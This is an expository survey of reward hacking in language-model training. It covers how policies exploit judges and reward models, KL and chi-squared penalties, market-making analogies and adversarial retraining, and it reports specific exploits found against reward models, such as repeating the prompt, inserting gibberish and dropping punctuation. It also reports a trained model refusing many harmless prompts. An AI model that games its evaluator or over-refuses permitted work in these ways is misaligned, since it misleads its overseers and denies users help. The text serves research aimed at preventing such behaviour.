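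The reward for "I don't know" also has to suit the policy's accuracy. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and "I don't know" scores 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or 75% for a penalty of 3. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a policy kept answering school mathematics problems at that penalty because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps. With a much larger penalty, it declined to answer even problems it had always solved before training.

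*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what a policy loses when it gets no useful scores. The policy explained the decisions of access-control rules, and a program could calculate exactly which of its stated reasons mattered. One verifier checked only whether an explanation gave the right decision. Nearly all the explanations did, so their scores were equal and the policy learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The true quality of the explanations slipped from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Training on exact scores raised it to 0.871, while training with a verifier that overrated padded explanations lowered it to 0.667. Equal scores did less harm than inflated ones, but the policy missed the substantial improvement that exact scores produced.

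### Sending doubtful answers to a better judge

A better judge makes it unnecessary to choose a payment, but only for answers that the first evaluator recognizes as doubtful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a reward model that compares two answers and estimates how unlike its training data they are. It sends unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RM-Bench, a test in which differences in style can mislead a reward model:

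| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The benefit was much smaller in reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1% without DeepSeek-R1 and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. The win rate was 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged a similar number of pairs chosen at random.

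Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold for declining so that the judge's error rate stays below a chosen limit. They use answers whose correctness is known to measure how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence. If 10 of the 100 verdicts above some level are wrong, the true error rate is below about 16% with 95% confidence, so that level would satisfy a 20% limit. When the judge isn't confident enough, it searches the web and tries again, and if it still isn't confident enough, it gives no verdict. With a 20% limit, a judge with 14 billion parameters gave verdicts on about 45% of answers to TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without searching.

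A judge could meet any such limit by scoring only the easiest answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) therefore recommends assessing agreement together with coverage, the share of answers that receive a verdict. The guarantee also assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, but training changes that distribution.

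Few studies have directly tested declining or deferring during training. The most informative is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A commercial model called Jev gave the probability that each response was harmful. In one version of the training, any response on which Jev was less than 93% confident either way went to a second judge, GPT-4o mini.

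On responses that people had already labeled, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones, or 11.2%, while sending 19.4% of responses to the second judge. Raising the threshold to 99% would have cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

During training, the second judge did not clearly improve safety. It also made Llama 3.1 8B overcautious. On a test of excessive refusals, Llama refused 39% to 50% of prompts, compared with 16% to 26% when it trained on Jev's probabilities alone. Among the doubtful responses that people later checked, the second judge caught seven of nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. It caught none of the ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one. These ten were borderline cases, and the two human annotators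 never agreed that any of them was harmful.

Expressing doubt through the score worked better than deferring. In the main Llama run with Jev's probability as the reward, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, as judged by another safety model. When Lee and colleagues rounded the probability to a pass or a fail, that share rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in another. Rounding gives a response that barely passes the same reward as one that is clearly safe, so training doesn't push the policy toward the safer one.

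Deferring when the members of an ensemble disagree would also miss confident errors that they all share. Moya and colleagues proved more generally that, when a check passes every correct answer, no rule that uses only the check's own record can guarantee fewer wrong passes without the risk of fewer correct answers.

Audits can supply the missing information. In the digit-replacement experiment, ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. Moya and colleagues then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the errors they found to steer each update away from wrong answers that had been accepted, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited everything. The prompts all invited the same exploit, which probably made a partial audit unusually effective.

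### Making the judge answer first

A judge's own attempt at a problem is another source of information, and it requires no labels. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) tested this on school mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. A separate check against the known answers measured accuracy but did not affect training.

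After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers to test questions, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's reward caused this inflation, since rewarding the model for correct answers instead raised accuracy by about three points without inflating the pass rate. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason before answering. It was right 84% of the time, and the judge's pass rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only nine points.

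Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers, although they had played no part in the training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each accepted in one of the three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
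| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8 | 55.2 |

According to Zhou, all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes the wrong answers look more plausible, so larger judges and judges from other companies accept them too. When Zhou trained against the unanimous verdict of three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in that training accepted wrong answers even more often.

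The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject anything doubtful. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only an exact match. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

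With this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems the policy gets wrong can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. This limit holds however the policy changes, provided that the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's. The policy can no longer search for the most convincing wrong answer, because at most one wrong answer to each problem will pass. When Zhou used the judge with hidden answers as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

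In these experiments, the judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the policy, which had its reasoning turned off. In a harder test, a judge chose the best of 16 computer programs. Writing its own solution first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 percentage points to 23, but the overestimate rose from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which usually got the problems wrong.

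A sensible rule would therefore let a judge score an answer only after committing to its own, and only on problems it can usually solve. Zhou's judge also scores answers to problems it can't usually solve, and it rejects every answer that differs from its own, so a correct answer earns the minimum score whenever the judge is wrong. A developer could instead have the judge solve each problem several times and withhold the score if its solutions disagree.

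Yue and Vance tested something close to this by rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, these models' average score was within 0.2 points out of 100 of that of models trained with the answer key. When asked for former-state capitals, they still answered about nine in ten of the questions they knew the answers to. The method still rewards mistakes that the model made consistently before training.

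Both methods need short answers that a program can compare, such as a number or the name of a city. Two good essays on the same subject won't match, and Zhou leaves open what a judge should commit to before scoring one.

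## What does a KL penalty protect against?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but does not change the reward model's scores. In market terms, it limits how much the policy can sell but does not correct the price. It prevents large losses only if the policy has to move far to reach the reward model's worst errors.

### Limiting volume

*GARDO* (2025), which introduces a method for training image generators, points out that under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's ratio of probabilities for two outputs is their ratio under π0 multiplied by exp((R1 − R2)/β). If π0 was equally likely to produce both, the one with the higher score becomes more likely even if it is worse, and the penalty does not correct this.

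Suppose a wrong answer scores one point more than a correct one. When the policy gives one of the two, it gives the wrong one 73% of the time at β = 1, 62% at β = 2 and 52% at β = 10. No value of β makes the correct answer more likely than the wrong one.

The same is true on average in the normal model, where value rises by σV²/β and error by σe²/β. Doubling β halves both, so each point of real improvement still comes with σe²/σV² points of error. An uncertainty penalty can improve that ratio because it lowers some scores more than others. Hahami and colleagues note that the penalty's coefficient can differ from β, so a developer can be more cautious about the scores without further restricting the policy's movement.

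The KL penalty is more like a limit on the size of a customer's order than like a spread. Unlike a spread, it brings in no money to cover losses.

In the normal model, the developer has no reason to set such a limit. The argument for a KL penalty is that errors may get worse as the policy moves further away.

### A guarantee for errors with normal tails

A standard result called the entropy inequality limits how much an average can change for a given KL divergence. For any quantity f,

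average of f under π ≤ KL divergence + log(average of exp(f) under π0).

Let f be t times the evaluator's error, measured from its average under π0, where t is any positive number. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σe, the last term is at most t²σe²/2. With a KL budget of K, dividing by t gives

exploitation loss ≤ K/t + tσe²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σe. Therefore

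exploitation loss ≤ σe√(2K).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the same argument to limit the gain in true reward.

With a KL budget of 8 nats, about the divergence that best-of-n sampling produces with 8,192 answers, the loss is at most 4σe. A budget of 2 nats halves that limit. The loss reaches the limit only if the policy uses its whole budget to exploit the reward model's errors. In the normal model with σV = σe, some of the budget goes to real improvement, and the loss at 8 nats is 2.8σe.

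The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trains the policy, how errors relate to value, or how much information the policy has about the evaluator. A KL budget therefore protects against even a fully informed policy, as long as the evaluator's errors have normal tails.

Measuring the standard deviation of the errors doesn't establish this. In the earlier example, one answer in a million scored 10 but was worth −5, and the other errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The exploit barely changes the overall standard deviation, but a normal-tailed bound that covers it needs a σe of about 2.9, which raises the guaranteed limit at 8 nats from 2 points to 11.4. A developer who checked 10,000 of π0's answers would have a 1% chance of seeing the exploit.

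### Heavy tails

For some distributions of error, no σe is large enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, proves that if scores are heavy-tailed under π0, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and still have a KL divergence from π0 arbitrarily close to zero.

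The proof constructs such a policy by raising the share of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a fixed number. Those outputs add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their share increased. As t rises, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the KL divergence falls towards zero.

For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.87. With c = 10, the construction gives:

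| Threshold t | Share above t under π0 | Share above t afterwards | KL cost (nats) | Rise in average error | Limit for normal errors with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the policy behaves as it did before training 99.9% of the time, so its true value hardly changes, but its score rises by 15 points. Increasing c would raise the score without limit.

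The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. Once the score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its exploits more extreme, and stay within the budget by letting its other answers get worse.

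If errors have light tails and are independent of value, average value instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that value has no upper limit. The result can fail if errors depend on value. In one of the paper's examples, value has a standard normal distribution, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average and are zero for all others. The evaluator is right on average at every level of value, but nearly all the extreme scores belong to mediocre answers, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average value back to where it started.

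### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and samples of this size could easily miss a one-in-a-million exploit.

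They therefore also searched for strings that Starling would overrate, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. The strings were so unlikely under the chat model that using them even occasionally produced a large divergence.

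The KL penalty is therefore a good defence against gibberish, but most of the exploits found in experiments are fluent text. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, list-style answers rose to about half of all answers. From a starting share of 8%, that rise would need a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats.

Moya and colleagues note that a KL bound guarantees a low rate of hacking only when hacking was rare under the reference policy and the bound itself is small. The table shows the largest share of answers that an exploit could reach:

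| Exploit's share under π0 | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 42% |

Making an exploit a thousand times rarer helps much less than lowering the KL limit, because the KL divergence needed to use it at a given rate grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. With a limit of 8 nats, a policy could use an exploit in two answers out of five even if it originally appeared in one in a billion.

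Developers can also cap the scores to remove heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### How large should the budget be?

A policy can benefit from a reward model only to the extent that the model contains information about what people prefer. Aouad and colleagues worked out how this depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theory, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses would be suitable answers to any given prompt. They prove that

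gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

The K in this formula comes from the entropy inequality. The other term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM.

A budget much larger than log(pM) therefore gives no further gain. If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a budget of about 4.1 nats and a gain of up to 2.9σ. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons raises these figures to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also construct a reward model that comes within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

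They recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM) and warn that a faster increase risks overoptimization. Their theorem doesn't show that a larger budget does any harm, though. The reward model in their construction scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so every score is regret-free. With those scores, extra KL would be wasted but harmless. The harm comes from reward models whose scores are wrong in ways the policy can exploit.

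To test the relationship with M, they used the reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward in place of human labelers. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a Qwen3 model and had this reward model compare them in pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

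For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log M. The two larger reward models gave clearer evidence for the square root. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate the optimum with a KL penalty gave similar results.

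These experiments strongly support the idea that returns to preference data diminish quickly. The experiments don't directly test the advice about K, because Aouad and colleagues measured how high the peak was but didn't fit a rule for where it occurred. They also didn't train any policies.

Raychev and colleagues did vary the penalty during training, in their experiments with short stories. They used online DPO, which learns from pairs of stories, and β again controls how closely the policy stays to its reference. They tried five values of β with a judge that answered directly, and the weakest penalty gave the best result. The peak gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1122 at β = 0.002, so the gold judge would prefer the second policy's stories to the first's about 99% of the time. The ratings didn't improve with every reduction in β, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

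All of these policies may have stayed well within the useful budget, which would reconcile this result with the advice to limit K. The recorded KL divergence was 0.06 at the strongest penalty and 0.89 at the weakest. The judges had trained on about 21,800 comparisons, which would support a budget of about 6 nats if p is 1%. If the recorded values are nats per story, even the weakest penalty kept the policy in the range where, by Aouad and colleagues' formula, moving further should help. However, the KL values are uncertain because Raychev and colleagues smoothed them before saving them. The sweep also stopped at 0.002, so it doesn't show how weak the penalty would have to be to do harm.

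### The same formula in a prediction market

The KL penalty has an exact counterpart in market theory. A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens, so their prices serve as forecasts. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets these prices automatically. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, describe the rule through a cost function. If traders hold q1 shares in the first outcome, q2 in the second and so on, the cost function is

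C(q) = b · log[exp(q1/b) + exp(q2/b) + … + exp(qN/b)].

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of a share in outcome i is exp(qi/b) divided by the sum in brackets. The parameter b sets the market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. With two outcomes and b = 10, buying ten shares in one of them raises its price from $0.50 to $0.73. With b = 100, the same purchase raises it only to $0.52.

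In training with a KL penalty, the highest possible value of the objective is

β · log[average of exp(R/β) under π0].

If π0 gives N answers equal probability, the training formula is, apart from a constant, Hanson's cost function with scores in place of shares and β in place of b. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) gives a version for a market maker that starts with unequal probabilities for the outcomes, and this version matches the training formula for any π0. The market's prices correspond to the trained policy's probabilities.

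Chen and Vaughan's analysis explains the match. They prove that a broad class of cost functions can be written as a maximization over probability distributions p:

C(q) = highest value of [p1q1 + p2q2 + … + pNqN − penalty(p)].

The distribution that achieves the maximum gives the market's prices. For Hanson's rule, the penalty is b times the KL divergence from equal probabilities, again apart from a constant. Setting prices in this market and training a policy with a KL penalty are therefore the same calculation.

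The roles here, however, are reversed from the rest of the comparison, where the reward model sets prices and the policy trades. The policy's probabilities are now the prices, and the reward model is the customer, who buys R shares in each answer. A high β corresponds to a liquid market, where the customer's purchases hardly move the price.

Results about the market maker's losses therefore don't carry over to the developer's losses. Hanson's market maker, starting from equal prices on N outcomes, can lose at most b · log N, or $6.93 with two outcomes and b = 10. The organizer accepts that loss as the cost of gathering forecasts. In training, the equivalent result is that the best achievable value of the objective is at most β · log(1/π0) below any answer's score, where π0 is that answer's starting probability. For a one-in-a-million answer and β = 0.1, that gap is at most 1.4 points. This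 bound limits how much score the developer gives up because of the penalty, but it implies nothing about true value.

Hanson's market also lets traders correct each other's mistakes. If one trader pushes a price too high, someone better informed can profit by pushing it back down. Training with a frozen reward model lacks this correction because the reward model is the only evaluator.

### Chi-squared penalties

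Chen and Vaughan's result allows other penalties, and each gives a different way to set prices. One is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π0 over the policy's answers, minus 1. With equal starting probabilities, it corresponds to the quadratic scoring rule, which prediction markets also use.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π0, so an answer that has become a million times more likely counts as 13.8, whereas it counts as a million in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence of the three changes fell from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, while their chi-squared divergence rose from 10,000 to a million.

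Limiting chi-squared also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the tails:

exploitation loss ≤ σe√(chi-squared divergence).

Here σe is the standard deviation of the errors on π0's answers, which a developer can estimate more easily than the size of the tails. With this penalty, an answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above some cutoff, instead of exponentially. In the one-in-a-million example, training with a KL penalty of β = 1 raised average value by 0.93, and the exploit grew to 1.2% of answers. With a chi-squared penalty and a coefficient of 0.1, average value rises by 1.43 and the exploit reaches only 0.005%. The drawback is that the chi-squared penalty penalizes a brilliant answer that π0 rarely gives as heavily as the exploit.

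Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about true reward. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared divergence)].

When r is 0.8 and the score has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation if the divergence is 1. If the divergence is 4, it no longer guarantees any improvement.

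They compared penalties in several settings, including a chatbot and simulations of traffic and insulin treatment. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Chatbot | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
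| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL, on situations and actions | – | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared, on situations and actions | – | −1.15 | −47.6 |

Any penalty was far better than none, but chi-squared was only slightly better than KL. For insulin, what the penalty measured mattered much more. An ordinary penalty compares the actions that the two policies take in the same situation, so it barely penalizes a policy that always gives slightly too little insulin, even though the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation prevents this. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but can differ for agents that act over many steps.

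Chi-squared penalties also work without a separate reward model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) changed one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. They proved that the resulting policy can compete with any policy whose answers the preference data covers well. Methods that rely on KL alone can need data that covers every policy they might choose, including bad ones.

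The selection rule in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the same penalty when choosing among sampled answers, without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n sampling, but rose and then stayed level with the chi-squared rule, because beyond a certain point the rule stopped favouring higher scores.

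*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to a wider family of measures called Rényi divergences, which includes the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where a KL budget can fail. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, Rényi penalties also kept the score closer to the gold reward than KL did.

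All these penalties work by discouraging rare answers, so they offer little protection against errors that are already common. Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50% requires a chi-squared divergence of only 2.4, while each of the three changes in the heavy-tailed example requires at least 10,000.

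## Does it help to update the evaluator or give it an informed critic?

A KL penalty leaves the evaluator's errors in place. Market makers respond more directly to informed trading by changing the price once they learn it is wrong. Developers can do something similar by retraining the evaluator. This has worked fairly well in experiments, but developers have to pay for the information that a market maker eventually gets for free. They can also leave the evaluator frozen and train a critic to argue against the policy's answers.

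### Racing to change a price

An out-of-date quote is a free option for other traders, so a dealer wants to withdraw it before anyone trades on it. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), argue that modern exchanges make this unnecessarily hard because they process orders continuously and one at a time. Suppose a dealer and nine equally fast firms see the same public news, which raises a share's value. The dealer sends a message to cancel its old ask, and the other nine send orders to buy at that price. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first, so the dealer loses nine times in ten, even though the other firms knew nothing it didn't. Dealers widen their spreads to cover these losses, and all the firms keep buying faster equipment.

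Cramton and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. On a continuous market, a trader who is one millisecond faster than the dealer wins every race to react to news. In a batch auction, that lead matters only if the news arrives during the one millisecond in every hundred when the trader still has time to act and the dealer doesn't. Even then, several fast traders bidding in the same auction would push the price up to the share's new value, so the dealer would lose little.

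In reinforcement learning, the policy already writes a batch of answers before each update. A developer could copy the auction by checking a few of those answers, correcting the evaluator and only then scoring the batch. Every reward would then come from an evaluator that had been updated on the policy's latest behaviour.

How well a market corrects its prices can matter more to market makers than how many informed traders they face. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) simulated market makers that learned four styles of quoting by reinforcement learning. In a calm market, the average final wealth of the four styles added up to −1.18 when 1% of the order flow was informed and 14.92 when 90% was. With few informed traders, the price drifted away from the asset's value, and market makers built up large positions before it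 snapped back. With many, the price usually stayed within a tick or two (a tick is the smallest possible price change) of the asset's value.

The trend was noisy. In a volatile market, the total was 6.76 when 10% of traders were informed and 2.69 when 99% were. When Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin let market conditions change, the market makers usually did worst with no informed traders, so adverse selection can't explain all of the losses in poorly informed markets. Much of the loss seems to come from prices that nobody corrects, and a frozen evaluator's scores are an extreme example of such prices.

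### Paying for the truth

A dealer who misprices a share eventually finds out, when the company reports its earnings or the news becomes public. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer also learns something from every order. A developer can't learn as much from the policy's choices. When a policy starts producing more answers of some kind, it may have found an improvement or an exploit, and the evaluator's scores alone can't show which. The developer has to pay for that information, usually by buying labels from people or a stronger model.

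A few labels are enough to detect a problem. In the example of a judge and 100 answers, a developer who checked 100 accepted answers after training would estimate their regret-free price to within about 0.05, which is precise enough to reveal the fall from 0.86 to 0.60. But that estimate wouldn't help the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. To repair the judge, the developer needs labels for each kind of answer that it misjudges. If there are 50 kinds and each needs 100 labels, the developer needs 5,000 labels, and the policy may then find another kind that the judge misjudges.

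### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the cycle of labelling, retraining and policy training four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them in place of human labellers. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most experiments, learned from these choices. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the small model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

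In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at those distances, as long as the policy restarted from its original weights each round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having four times as much data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first one, which had the same number, so collecting labels on the current policy's answers helps too.

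Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The normal model suggests a reason. Suppose a policy trains for a time t without a KL penalty, and the developer uses n reward models in turn, each for an equal part of that time. A share s of the variance of their errors comes from blind spots that all of them have, and the rest is new each time. Measured against the latest reward model,

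exploitation loss = σe²t · [s + (1 − s)/n].

If s is 0.2, two reward models cut the loss to 60% of what it would be with one, three cut it to 47%, and four to 40%, but no number of them can cut it below 20%. This formula is an inference, and it describes a policy that trains continuously, without going back to its original weights.

It also assumes that old exploits do no harm once the evaluator stops rewarding them, but in practice they did. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, partly because its answers had become so uniform that it had few alternatives to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of earlier and later weights worked better but did not fix the worst runs. A dealer stops losing money on a bad price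 as soon as he corrects it, but a policy keeps the habits it learned under the old reward. Going back to the original weights removes those habits, but it also discards whatever the policy had properly learned.

In every round, the new reward model's scores also began to diverge from the gold scores once the policy had moved well beyond the newly labelled answers.

### Looking for exploits before the policy does

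A developer can also search for a reward model's errors in advance, much as a bank might pay its own staff to trade against its quotes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adv-RM, which trains an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker's reward is R1 − λR2, where R1 is the target's score, R2 is the second model's score and λ is about 10. If R1 isn't higher than the target's average score for ordinary answers, the attacker receives a large penalty instead.

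The attacks worked on three of the best reward models then available. An attack counted as successful if the reward model rated the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but people preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Successful attacks | An exploit that the attacker found |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
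| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | No punctuation |

Policies that had trained for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. Their answers tended to have minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, without being much worse than ordinary answers.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an attacker's answer. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a test with a gold reward model, though, the policy's best reward was only slightly higher. The method mostly delays hacking, and it triples the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

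Adv-RM needs no human labels because it treats an answer as bad if the second reward model gives it a very low score. The success rates in the table suggest that this assumption is wrong for up to a fifth of the attacks on the larger models. The method also can't find errors that both reward models share, the same weakness that limits ensembles. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement therefore seems better suited to finding exploits than to adjusting the score of every answer.

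An evaluator may be too weak for retraining to help, even when the correct labels are always known. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a critic to tell real reasoning, written by an existing family of models, from a generator's imitations, so the researchers always knew the right answer. The first critic was smaller than the generator, and within a few hundred steps it learned shortcuts that worked on test pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. With a critic at least as large as the generator, the imitations scored about as well as the real reasoning after five rounds of training the two together.

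### Hiding and refreshing the test

Changing a price does less good if traders can predict the new one. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with public benchmarks. In their model, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a company decides what its AI model should be good at. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the company has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws its tasks at random and in secret, the company does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

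Secrecy wears off, because every round of testing reveals the tasks it used. Suppose that N tasks matter in total, the evaluator uses k of them per round, and B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. Truong and colleagues prove that, if the company starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the loss to society after t rounds is at most

4B · kt/(kt + N).

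The loss can't exceed B in any case, so this guarantee adds nothing once the fraction passes one quarter. With 400 tasks in total, that happens after about 17 rounds if each round uses 8 tasks, and after about four if each uses 32. Using fewer tasks per round leaks less information but makes the scores noisier.

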